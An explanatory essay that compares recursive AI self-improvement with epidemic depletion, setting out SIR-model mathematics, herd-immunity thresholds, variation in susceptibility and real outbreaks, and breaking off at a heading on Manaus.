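# Epidemic depletion as a model of running out of easy AI research ideas

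## Self-improving AI research compared with an epidemic

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. This resembles an epidemic, because each improvement in AI can help researchers to find more improvements, just as each case of an infectious disease can cause more cases. Epidemics end partly because they run out of people to infect. Sceptics suspect that AI research would similarly slow as the easy improvements run out and the remaining ones take more work.

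### How the loop works

Laboratories train an AI system by running a learning program over a very large dataset on thousands of specialised chips. They can get a better system by adding computing power or by finding better methods. Economists measure the methods by their algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power they need to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the basic text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

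A feedback loop forms when AI systems do some of the AI research, as they now do at the leading laboratories. If researchers find a better training method, the same chips can produce a more capable system or run more copies of one. The system writes code, proposes experiments and analyses results, so the next method is found sooner and used in the next system. People may still take part at every stage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes human researchers, computers and testing procedures in the loop along with the AI models. It counts only the share of the AI's contribution that survives the whole process and reaches a successor, so a good idea adds nothing if nobody has the time or the chips to test it.

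Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, noted that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth that needs no human help. Under the broadest definition, almost every technology qualifies, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring the gains to continue along a sequence of systems that each help produce the next. So how much further improvement each improvement brings matters more than whether AI contributes to AI research, which it already does.

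### More or less than one

The reproduction number of a disease is the average number of people one case infects. Each generation of cases is larger than the last when this number is above one, and smaller when it is below one. Its starting value, the basic reproduction number, assumes that everyone is susceptible, meaning that everyone can still catch the disease. The basic reproduction number is between 12 and 18 for measles and about 1.3 for ordinary seasonal influenza. For MERS, a coronavirus that people sometimes catch from camels, it is about 0.5, which is why MERS outbreaks tend to die out without spreading through whole populations.

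The reproduction number measures how many infections each case causes, but not how quickly. A disease with a reproduction number of two that takes three days to pass from one case to the next will spread faster than a disease with a reproduction number of four that takes three weeks. Timing also matters in AI research, where *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "generation time" for the length of one pass through the research loop and treats it as a neglected influence on how an acceleration would unfold.

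When a new method makes AI systems 10 per cent more efficient, those systems can help more with research, which leads to further improvement. If that further improvement is 10 per cent or more, the effect keeps reproducing itself. If it is 5 per cent, which then leads to 2.5 per cent, and so on, the later gains together add about as much as the first, and the effect dies out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it credits to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. A proportional gain in software leads to a more than proportional gain in what the AI systems doing the research produce next in a foom, and to a less than proportional gain in a fizzle.

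The comparison with an epidemic can mislead when a research process is below one. Cases of a disease then dwindle towards zero, but in AI research people and chips go on producing improvements, which just don't build on each other strongly enough to make progress accelerate. Progress can still be very fast, as Burtsev points out, if enough money and effort go in. Conversely, a process that has just risen above one may look ordinary for a while.

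The number of people each case infects can also start above one and then fall. Suppose each case of a disease infects two people at first. Once half the population is immune, half of the contacts that would have spread the disease no longer do, and each case infects one person on average. The shrinking supply of susceptible people is enough to cause this fall, even if the germ and people's habits stay the same.

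Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar in AI research, which they call a "growth spurt". One of their examples is a kernel, a low-level routine that does the arithmetic on a chip. If it already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's possible speed, it can at most become twice as fast. Another is a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI helps with only one. If each part accounts for half of the computing cost, AI can't cut the total by more than half. Their rough calibration suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening, so the process may not have started above one.

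### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's pile

The worry goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

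The premise is too weak to support that conclusion, because it guarantees that each machine can design a better one but not how much better. If each improvement is half the size of the last, as with 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but intelligence levels off. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that can be designed.

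The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is what returns come from "cognitive reinvestment", or using intelligence to produce more intelligence. Yudkowsky began with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced, which is equivalent to an epidemic's reproduction number. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose each time and then settled at a new plateau. At the last stage, this average rose just above one, to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later.

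Yudkowsky offered the pile as a simple case to start from, not as evidence about AI. The pile ran for twenty-eight minutes at very low power and consumed practically none of its uranium, so its multiplication factor stayed where the operators had set it. But a large epidemic uses up its supply of susceptible people, so its reproduction number falls even if nobody intervenes.

Yudkowsky's paper also included this possibility, as the first of its positions, the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most interesting problems involve a search through an enormous number of possibilities, and the easy finds run out quickly. Each tenfold increase in work then yields only one more step of the same size. Millions of copies of a mind like John von Neumann's, Yudkowsky's example of the top of the human range, would accomplish only modestly more than one. He placed "combustion" between the fizzle and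 the explosion. In combustion, AI speeds up the economy gradually and the number stays close to one, as he thought it had for the world economy over many decades.

Yudkowsky expected the explosion, and much of his case bears on whether the easy ideas run out. He noted that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is not much like laboratory research. He also conceded that every discovery is a one-time gain, since "you cannot invent the steam engine twice", but saw no reason to expect these gains to stop at any particular point.

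Yudkowsky's argument from computer chips is harder to set aside. Human engineers improved chips at a steady exponential pace for decades, even though their brains did not get any faster. AIs running on the improving chips ought to make faster progress, unless chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AIs took over the work, which would be an odd coincidence. Yudkowsky allowed that the difficulty might rise later, but said there would be a "bonanza" until then.

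This is a good reply to anyone who expects research to become suddenly much harder at the moment of automation. It works less well against a gradual rise in difficulty, because difficulty depends on how much researchers have already found, not on the date. If AI systems did twenty years' worth of research in one year, they would face twenty years' worth of rising difficulty in that year. Likewise, a fast epidemic depletes its susceptible people sooner than a slow one, and this requires no coincidence.

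In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had seriously defended, at length, the view that AI self-improvement would fizzle out. The philosopher David Thorstad has since come closer than most. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the prediction of AI systems quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. One of his reasons is that ideas tend to become harder to find. He concludes that people should consider such growth unlikely until stronger evidence turns up, which falls short of showing that the easy ideas will run out.

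### Low-hanging fruit

People usually illustrate this doubt with an orchard. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) describes a picker who at first finds the lowest branches full of fruit, and later has to jump, climb or fetch a stepladder. The picker might gather 200 apples in the first hour, 100 in the fifth and 40 in the tenth, despite working just as hard, because the remaining apples hang higher. The owner can keep the daily harvest constant by hiring more pickers, so someone who saw only the daily total would not notice that each picker was gathering less.

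Research productivity corresponds to apples per picker per hour. It is proportional progress, such as per cent a year, per unit of research effort. If a field improves by 30 per cent a year with 100 researchers, and later improves at the same rate with 200, its research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues, economists cited in *From Grind to Grasp*, found rising research effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

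Falling research productivity does not by itself show whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to illustrate how improvements become harder. Yudkowsky used the same industry to argue the opposite, since the chip maker Intel had to spend exponentially more on research but the computing power of its chips grew even faster. Both descriptions are right. For a self-improving system, the outcome depends on how these two growth rates compare, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the conventional test. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, the returns to research outweigh the increasing difficulty, at least in models that set no limit on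 how many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

The comparison of easy ideas to low-hanging fruit can also be questioned, because some inventions make harder ideas easier to reach and others open new areas of research. The *Works in Progress* article describes the comparison in order to question it, as its title suggests.

### Matching the parts

François Chollet, an AI researcher, came close to an epidemic model of research in his essay *The Singularity is not coming*. He imagined a new scientific field as a finite set of potential discoveries, say a hundred, with the founders making the easy and important ones. The set of remaining discoveries shrinks as people make them, much as the number of susceptible people falls during an epidemic.

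| In an epidemic | Candidate counterpart in AI research |
|---|---|
| Infected people, who can pass the disease on | Improvements already at work in AI systems, which help to find further improvements |
| Susceptible people, who can still catch it | Improvements that nobody has found yet |
| A new infection, which moves one person from the susceptible to the infected | A discovery, which moves one improvement from the unfound to the found |
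| Recovery, after which a person no longer infects anyone | Does a discovery ever stop helping? |
| Reproduction number: further infections per case | Further improvement that one improvement brings, set against the added difficulty of what remains |
| Generation time: from one infection to the next | Time from an improvement to the next one that it helps to produce |

It is not yet clear what, if anything, corresponds to recovery in AI research. People with influenza are infectious for some days and then stop. If they didn't, the disease would keep spreading until it had reached nearly everyone. A better training method does not obviously lose its effect over time. Newer methods may replace it, or all later methods may incorporate it.

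### Steady or rising difficulty

The entry for susceptible people is also ambiguous, because "ideas get harder to find" can mean two different things. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do in a month, and that the first doubling takes twelve months. The pace of later doublings then depends on how much more work each one takes than the one before.

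| Doubling of efficiency | Work always grows 1.5 times | Work always grows 3 times | Work grows 1.5 times, then 1.75, 2 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months | 7.9 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 60.8 months | 9.8 months |

Ideas get harder in every column. Where the work always grows by half, progress keeps accelerating because the AI researchers double their output each time, which more than covers the extra work. Where the work always triples, the acceleration never begins. A steady rate of hardening can therefore prevent a self-reinforcing process from starting, but it cannot by itself stop one that is already running. Only the last column shows an acceleration that starts and then ends, and it ends because the rate of hardening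 increased.

Difficulty must eventually rise in this way. If the pattern in the 1.5 column held forever, the system would double infinitely many times in four years, which no physical machine can do. The disagreement is therefore about whether the rise begins after a doubling or two, or after so many that it hardly matters to the people living through it.

An epidemic in a closed population belongs in the last column because each infection removes a larger share of the people still susceptible. When a hundred people are susceptible, one infection removes a hundredth of them, and when ten are left, it removes a tenth. Chollet's essay contains both patterns, since his set of discoveries is finite but he also supposes that each major discovery multiplies the effort for the next by "a certain factor". An orchard could also fit either pattern, with fruit at ever greater heights or a top branch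 above which there is none. Whether AI research would slow as an epidemic does depends on whether the supply of ideas is finite and, if so, how close it is to running out.

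## How an epidemic slows as susceptible people run out

An epidemic can end while many people could still catch the disease, even if the germ stays as infectious as it was on the first day. *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) showed this at a time when people commonly thought epidemics ended because the disease had infected everyone it could or because the germ had weakened. Epidemiologists now call the simplest version of the paper's model the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model. It gives exact answers for when a self-reinforcing process starts to decline and how much of its supply it has used up by the time it stops. Both questions also matter for AI research.

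### The SIR model

Everyone in the model is susceptible, infected or recovered, and recovered people can neither catch the disease nor pass it on. Kermack and McKendrick counted the dead together with the recovered, since they too have left the chain of infection. If s is the susceptible share of the population and i is the infected share, two equations describe how these shares change over time:

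ds/dt = −b·s·i

di/dt = b·s·i − γ·i

Each infected person meets b people a day closely enough to pass on the disease. A share s of those meetings are with susceptible people, so each infected person causes b·s new cases a day, and all the infected people together cause b·s·i. The newly infected people move from the susceptible group to the infected group. Infected people recover at a rate of γ a day. If people stay infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2.

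A case lasts 1/γ days on average and causes b new cases a day when everyone is susceptible, so the basic reproduction number is R0 = b/γ. Once some people have had the disease, each case causes fewer others, and the effective reproduction number is Re = R0·s, where s is the fraction of the population still susceptible. If b is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, R0 is 2, and Re falls to 1.5 once a quarter of the population has caught the disease.

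The second equation is easier to interpret in the form di/dt = γ·(Re − 1)·i. In the example, the number of infected people rises by 20 per cent a day at first, by 16 per cent a day once a tenth of the population has caught the disease, and by 10 per cent a day once a quarter has. The slowdown starts with the first case, but growth in the early weeks is very close to exponential.

Each infection lowers Re by the same amount, so the proportional fall per infection gets larger as susceptible people run out. This rising rate of hardening can turn growth into decline.

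### The herd-immunity threshold

Infections peak when each infected person infects exactly one other before recovering (Re = 1). At that point di/dt = 0, so b·s = γ and s = 1/R0. By then, a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population, called the herd-immunity threshold, has caught the disease. The threshold is a third of the population when R0 is 1.5, half when R0 is 2, and two thirds when R0 is 3.

Kermack and McKendrick explained that an epidemic peaks when the susceptible population falls to a threshold, below which an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect someone else. They described the threshold as a population density and did not use the term R0. A crowded town might be above the threshold for a given disease while a sparsely populated district was below it. A place at the threshold could stay free of epidemics for years, then suffer a large one if its population grew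 slightly or the germ became slightly more infectious.

### Past the threshold

The epidemic does not stop at the threshold, because that is when the largest number of people are infected. Working out how far it goes requires an equation that links s and i without involving time. Dividing the second SIR equation by the first gives one:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s)

The −1 is there because everyone who leaves the susceptible group joins the infected group. The other term accounts for people who recover in the meantime. Adding up these small changes from the start of the epidemic, when s is almost 1 and i is almost 0, gives

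i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here 1 − s is everyone who has ever caught the disease. The logarithm is negative, and it subtracts those who have already recovered. At the peak, s is 1/R0, so with an R0 of 2 the infected share is 1 − 0.5 − 0.35, or about 15 per cent of the population.

When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected, so i is zero and ln(s) = −R0·(1 − s). The final size z is the share of people who caught the disease, or 1 − s. Substituting it in and removing the logarithm gives the final-size relation:

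z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Since z appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by repeated guessing. With an R0 of 2, a guess of 0.7 gives 0.753 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.753 back in gives 0.778, and further rounds settle at 0.797. So about 80 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease, even though the epidemic began to decline when 50 per cent had caught it.

| R0 | Herd-immunity threshold | Infected at the peak | Final size | Overshoot |
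|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% | 25 points |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 30 points |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% | 27 points |

The overshoot is the final size minus the threshold. With an R0 of 2, the 15 per cent who are infected at the peak each infect slightly less than one other person on average, and those people infect fewer still. The chains of infection shrink, but so many are under way that they reach another 30 per cent of the population before they die out. That is about two further cases for every person infected at the peak. From the peak on, the epidemic is a "fizzle" in the sense used for AI research, because each generation is smaller than the last, but more than a third of all cases are still to come. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists warned in *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* that reaching the threshold does not end the epidemic.

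Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* that the overshoot in the SIR model cannot exceed 29.8 per cent of the population. They wrote the overshoot as 1/R0 minus the share of people still susceptible at the end, used the final-size relation to express R0 in terms of that share, and found the value that makes the overshoot largest. The maximum occurs at an R0 of about 2.15, when five out of six people catch the disease.

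The overshoot is largest at a middling R0 because a more infectious disease infects more people in total but also infects a larger share of them before the peak. With an R0 of 1.5, 43 per cent of all cases come after the peak, compared with 29 per cent with an R0 of 3. When R0 is barely above one, the cases split almost evenly before and after the peak. With an R0 of 1.1, the threshold is about 9 per cent and the final size is just under 18 per cent. Kermack and McKendrick found that in a small epidemic, the susceptible population ends about as far below the threshold level as it started above it.

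The exact bound on overshoot assumes that new infections are proportional to the number of susceptible people. In *Upper Bounds on Overshoot in SIR Models with Nonlinear Incidence*, Nguyen (2023) analysed a case where infections rise more than proportionally with that number. The maximum overshoot was almost the same, at 29.6 per cent, but overshoot stayed large over a wider range of R0.

### Why some people never catch the disease

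The final-size relation can also be explained by chance. Each infected person has, on average, R0 contacts close enough to pass on the disease. If a share z of the population becomes infected, the average person therefore receives R0·z such contacts. The contacts fall at random, so some people receive several and others none. The chance of receiving none, and so escaping infection, is exp(−R0·z). With an R0 of 2, the average person receives 1.6 infectious contacts, and 20 per cent of people receive none. With an R0 of 3, the average is 2.8, and 6 per cent receive none.

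Some susceptible people escape infection because infected people recover before passing it to them. Without recovery, the epidemic's growth would still slow as susceptible people became scarcer, but the number of infected people would never fall, and everyone would eventually be infected.

A very infectious disease infects almost everyone. In a population of one million, the final-size relation predicts that a disease with an R0 of 12, at the low end of the range for measles, leaves about six people uninfected. With an R0 of 15, it predicts a third of a person, which is impossible. Kermack and McKendrick warned that their equations do not strictly hold once the population has fallen to small numbers.

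The final-size relation contains only R0, the ratio of b to γ, so the final size does not depend on how fast the disease spreads. If people both passed on the disease and recovered twice as quickly, the epidemic would end in half the time and infect the same number of people.

### The assumptions behind these results

These formulas hold for a closed population, where nobody moves in and no births add susceptible people. They also require that any infected person is equally likely to meet anyone else, and that people do not change their behaviour as the disease spreads. Real populations break all of these conditions to some degree.

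Immunity also has to be complete and lasting. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, worked out what happens when it is only partial. For a disease with an R0 of 3, the herd-immunity threshold rises from 67 to 83 per cent if recovered people are a fifth as likely to catch it as they were before. If they are more than a third (1/R0) as likely, there is no threshold, because the disease can keep circulating even when everyone has already had it.

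Kermack and McKendrick also assumed that everyone is equally susceptible at the start, so the last susceptible person is as easy to infect as the first. The epidemic slows only because infected people increasingly meet people who have already had the disease. The model therefore has no equivalent of low-hanging fruit, which would be people who catch the disease much more easily than others and so tend to be infected first.

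### When some people are more susceptible than others

Suppose that half the population is nine times as likely to catch a disease as the other half. If the average susceptibility is 1, the two halves have susceptibilities of 1.8 and 0.2. By the time 34 per cent of the population has caught the disease, 86 per cent of the cases have been in the more susceptible half. The people who have not caught it are on average 70 per cent as susceptible as the population was at the start. Re has therefore fallen by 54 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in a uniform population. If R0 is 2, infections peak when about 32 per cent of people have caught the disease, compared with 50 per cent in a uniform population.

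The most susceptible people tend to catch the disease early, which Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) call selective depletion in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*. The epidemic then slows both because fewer susceptible people remain and because those who remain are harder to infect.

Montalbán and colleagues derived an exact formula for populations in which susceptibility follows a gamma distribution. This distribution can describe anything from a nearly uniform population to one in which most people are well below average and a few are far above it. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures the spread. At a CV of 1, about 63 per cent of people are less susceptible than average and 5 per cent are more than three times as susceptible.

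The formula is easiest to derive when the CV is 1. Let k stand for the total infection pressure that the epidemic has put on the population so far. The chance that a person with susceptibility x has escaped is exp(−x·k). Adding this up over everyone gives a susceptible share s of 1/(1 + k). The average susceptibility of the people who remain also turns out to be 1/(1 + k). Multiplying R0 by the number of people left and by how susceptible they are gives Re = R0·s². For other values of the CV, the same steps give

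Re = R0·s^(1 + CV²)

In a uniform population the CV is zero and the formula reduces to R0·s. At a CV of 1, the first tenth of the population to catch the disease lowers Re by 19 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Setting Re equal to 1 gives the herd-immunity threshold:

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))

With an R0 of 3 and a CV of 1, s² must fall to a third, so s must fall to 0.58. The threshold is therefore about 42 per cent instead of 67 per cent. With a CV of 2, it is about 20 per cent.

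This lower threshold applies only when people become immune by catching the disease. The classical threshold, 1 − 1/R0, comes from work on vaccination. If a share v of the population receives a perfect vaccine at random, each case infects (1 − v)·R0 others, which equals one when v is 1 − 1/R0. In a uniform, evenly mixed population, immunity from vaccination and from infection are mathematically equivalent, according to *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks* (2023). When people vary in susceptibility, random vaccination protects a cross-section of the population, so it still has to reach 67 per cent when R0 is 3. Infection reaches the most susceptible people first, so fewer people need to become immune.

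Variation in how many contacts people have lowers the threshold further. Someone with many contacts is more likely to catch the disease and then infects more people, so their immunity slows the spread in both ways. Montalbán and colleagues found an exponent of 1 + 2·CV² in this case. With an R0 of 3 and a CV of 1, the threshold is about 31 per cent.

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, found a similar effect without using a gamma distribution. They divided a model population into six age groups, with contact rates based on a survey, and into three levels of social activity. A quarter of each age group had half the normal number of contacts and a quarter had twice as many as normal. They then calculated what share of the population one epidemic would have to infect to leave just enough immunity to prevent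 another. With an R0 of 2.5, the share was 43 per cent instead of the classical 60 per cent. In that epidemic, 72 per cent of the most active people aged 20 to 39 caught the disease, compared with 15 per cent of the least active people aged 60 and over.

Differences in activity alone lowered the threshold to 46.3 per cent, while differences in age alone lowered it only to 55.8 per cent. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily, so they presented their numbers as an illustration and not as an estimate for COVID-19. Their results still provide a check on the gamma formula. The three activity levels have a CV of 0.48, for which the formula for varying contacts gives a threshold of 46.4 per cent, close to the model's 46.3 per cent. The two methods also agree to within 0.2 percentage points when R0 is 2 or 3.

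### Smaller epidemics, with a caveat

Variation in susceptibility reduces the final size of an epidemic as well as the threshold. In *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*, Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026) derived a final-size equation for any distribution of susceptibility. When the distribution is gamma with a CV of 1, the final size is 1 − 1/R0, which is the share of people that an epidemic in a uniform population would have infected by its peak.

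| R0 | Threshold, uniform | Threshold, CV of 1 | Final size, uniform | Final size, CV of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 18% | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 94% | 67% |

Izyumtseva and colleagues proved that, among populations with the same average susceptibility, a uniform one always has the largest epidemic. This is because, compared with a person of average susceptibility, very resistant people gain more chance of escaping infection than very susceptible people lose. Under an infection pressure of 1, a person of average susceptibility has a 37 per cent chance of escaping. In the population whose two halves differ in susceptibility, the more susceptible people have a 17 per cent chance and the less susceptible an 82 per cent chance, for an average of 49 per cent.

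They also proved that the average susceptibility of the remaining people falls at a rate equal to the variance of their susceptibility. Selective depletion is therefore strongest while the remaining people differ a lot, and it stops once they are all alike. If ideas differ in difficulty in the same way, a field would slow sharply while its easy discoveries were running out, and more gently once the remaining ones were about equally hard.

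Variation in susceptibility makes epidemics smaller when the populations compared have equal average susceptibility, but not in general, as Izyumtseva and colleagues pointed out. They also compared populations with equal average resistance, meaning the amount of infection pressure that people withstand before they catch the disease. In the population with two unequal halves, the less susceptible people have very high resistance, which raises the average. A uniform population with the same average resistance would have a susceptibility of only 0.36. A disease with an R0 of 2 in the mixed population would infect 51 per cent of it, but the same disease would have an R0 of 0.72 in the uniform population and could not cause an epidemic there.

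The differences between people also have to last, because an epidemic does not permanently use up the people who spread it most if the people with the most contacts change from month to month. Tkachenko, Maslov and Elbanna (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, found that infections can then peak well below the herd-immunity threshold, in a state they call transient collective immunity. This protection wears off as people's social activity changes, and another wave can follow.

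The early growth of an epidemic does not show how much people vary in susceptibility. At the start the pool of susceptible people has not been depleted, so R0 depends only on average susceptibility, and two populations with very different spreads can produce the same early curve. *Power-Law Population Heterogeneity Governs Epidemic Waves* (Neipel, Bauermann and colleagues, 2020) compares two such epidemics, both with an R0 of 2.5. In a uniform population, infections peak after 60 per cent of people have caught the disease, and 89 per cent catch it in the end. In a population with a coefficient of variation of about 3.2, infections peak after 8 per cent have caught it, and 14 per cent catch it in the end. The paper's model could fit German data from early 2020 either with a uniform population held back by restrictions or with a highly varied one in which the epidemic was ending mostly by itself.

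## What real epidemics show about depletion

### Influenza in a boarding school

In January 1978 influenza broke out at a boarding school in the north of England. Of the 763 boys, 512 spent time in bed with it, according to R Documentation's *Boarding school influenza data*, which takes its figures from a *British Medical Journal* report that March. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) dates the outbreak from 22 January to 4 February. The boys lived together and few people came or went, which is close to what the SIR model assumes. Many textbooks use the outbreak as an example.

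The model's curve resembles the daily count of boys in bed. *Application of SIR epidemiological model* (2016) gives the usual fit, with boys infectious for 2.2 days on average and an R0 of 3.65. By the final-size relation, a disease with that R0 should infect 97 per cent of the school, or about 740 boys, but only 67 per cent fell ill. The mathematician Michael Li, in *An Epidemic Enigma*, pointed out that the textbook examples never checked this. Some later work also gets the total wrong. For example, *A Statistical Framework for the Adaptive Management of Epidemiological Interventions* has all 763 boys catching the disease.

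Lowering R0 to 1.66 would give the right total, but then only about 70 boys would have been infected at the peak, far fewer than were in bed.

*The 1978 English boarding school influenza outbreak* (Avilov, Li and colleagues, 2024) fits a model to both the daily counts and the total. In this model, boys are infectious for just under two days before they go to bed and infect no one afterwards, so the number in bed lags behind the spread of the virus. Some boys can also be immune from the start. The best fit had an R0 of 8.1 and 249 immune boys, and the virus reached practically everyone else. Depletion still ended the outbreak, but a larger share of the susceptible boys had been infected by the end than in the SIR model.

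Avilov and colleagues suggested two reasons why a third of the boys might have been out of reach. In October 1977, 630 boys had received an influenza vaccine, which did not cover this strain but may have given some protection. The boys also lived in separate houses, most with about 60 boys each, so the virus may have missed some groups of friends. But the model also fitted reasonably well with no immune boys, so it is unclear from the data whether a third really were out of reach. In *Model fit vs. predictive reliability*, Tverskoi and Rempala (2025) found that the model's estimate of R0 was very sensitive to small changes in the data. They preferred a simpler SIR model with an element of chance, which fitted the past slightly worse but gave steadier predictions.

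Other closed communities had very different outcomes. *An analysis of influenza outbreaks in institutions and enclosed societies* uses records from 43 institutions between 1890 and 2009. The median share of people who fell ill was 73 per cent in 1957, compared with 14 per cent in a 1984 outbreak. Most of the records omit people's earlier exposure to influenza, so the number who were susceptible at the start is unknown.

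### Plague in Bombay

Kermack and McKendrick tested their model on the 1906 plague epidemic in Bombay. Their curve matched the data well, which seemed to confirm that the epidemic ended because infection had reduced the number of susceptible people.

*John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* recounts, following the mathematician Nicolas Bacaër, that they had misread the data. The people of Bombay were mostly catching plague from animals. Plague had risen and fallen with the seasons among the city's rats and mice since at least 1897, so the human epidemic would have ended when the season did, however many susceptible people remained. A good fit to a single rise and fall is therefore weak evidence for depletion, because many processes produce a curve of that shape.

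### Measles and the supply of children

Measles gives better evidence because it repeatedly depleted the same populations. Before vaccination, almost every child caught it and recovery gave lifelong immunity, so only births could replace the susceptible people.

Adding births and deaths to the SIR model, at a rate of μ a year, changes the equation for the susceptible share to

ds/dt = μ − b·s·i − μ·s

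The population now has a steady state in which the disease never dies out. The number of infected people stays constant only if each case causes, on average, exactly one other. This means R0·s = 1, where s is the susceptible share, so s = 1/R0. If s were higher, cases would grow and use up the surplus. If it were lower, cases would fall and births would make up the shortfall.

In a city of one million people who live for 70 years on average, about 14,300 children are born each year. If measles has an R0 of 15, then in the steady state one person in 15 is susceptible, or about 67,000 people, and about 13,300 people catch it each year. A child therefore catches measles at about age five on average, which fits its reputation as a disease of early childhood.

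A more infectious strain would hardly change the number of infections per year. If R0 doubled to 30, the number of susceptible people would halve, but yearly infections would rise only from 13,300 to 13,800, because births limit them in the long run. Research could settle into a similar state if new ideas kept arriving, as newborns do.

Real cities rarely sat at the steady state. In England and Wales in the 1950s, large measles epidemics came about every second year. Suppose one leaves 55,000 susceptible people in the example city. Each case then causes fewer than one other, so cases dwindle while births rebuild the pool, which takes about ten months to get back to 67,000. Cases then start to grow again, but from so few that the pool keeps filling for many more months. By the time infections outnumber births, the pool is well above 67,000, and the next epidemic drives it well below. In the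 simplest model, these swings shrink over the years towards the steady state. In real cities, children returning to school each autumn helped to keep the swings going.

People can also become susceptible again when their immunity lapses. *Prior immunity helps to explain wave-like behaviour of pandemic influenza in 1918-9* fits a model to records of who fell ill in each of the pandemic's three waves. It estimates that only about 52 per cent of people were susceptible before the first wave. Protection from before the pandemic then lapsed in 57 per cent of those who had it, and protection from the new virus lapsed in 35 per cent, which gave later waves more people to infect. Only 39 to 48 per cent of the infections that gave immunity also led to reported symptoms, so a count of the sick can miss more than half of the depletion.

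### The dispute over low Covid-19 thresholds

In 2020, a group that included Gomes fitted models to the first waves of Covid-19 while they were still under way, letting susceptibility vary from person to person. The group estimated the herd-immunity threshold at 10 to 20 per cent. *COVID-19*, a review critical of lockdowns, quotes this estimate alongside the 43 per cent of Britton and colleagues and the classical 60 per cent. If the lowest estimate was right, places that had been through one bad wave might already have passed the threshold.

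This required people to differ a great deal in susceptibility. With an R0 of 3, the gamma formula gives a threshold of 10 to 20 per cent only if the coefficient of variation is between about 2 and 3, and nobody had measured it directly. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, called the effect "almost impossible to measure or quantify". They also showed that in a model it is equivalent to giving part of the population complete immunity from the start, much like the 249 boys.

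The other explanation for the early declines was that people had changed their behaviour. They stayed at home, some by choice and some because governments closed schools and workplaces. If c is the share of normal contacts that people still have, then

Re = R0·s·c

With an R0 of 3, Re falls to one when 67 per cent of people are immune, which is the classical threshold. It also falls to one when only 10 per cent are immune and everyone cuts their contacts by 63 per cent. The case curve depends on the product of s, the share of people still susceptible, and c, the contact rate relative to normal, so a model that leaves out c will attribute the whole decline to s.

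Ignoring behaviour can also distort estimates of R0. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* tests models on simulated epidemics in which people grew more cautious as cases and deaths mounted. Models that left out this caution had to fit a brief rise and a long decline with a single transmission rate. They estimated R0 at about one and predicted fewer than ten infections on average.

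When people go back to normal, Re stays at one if immunity brought it down to that level, but jumps back to 2.7 if caution caused most of the drop, as in the example with 10 per cent immune. Britton and colleagues had warned that infections would resurge if governments eased very strict measures too quickly. Many European and Asian countries did have a resurgence, which suggests that most of their people were still susceptible after the first wave.

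### Manaus

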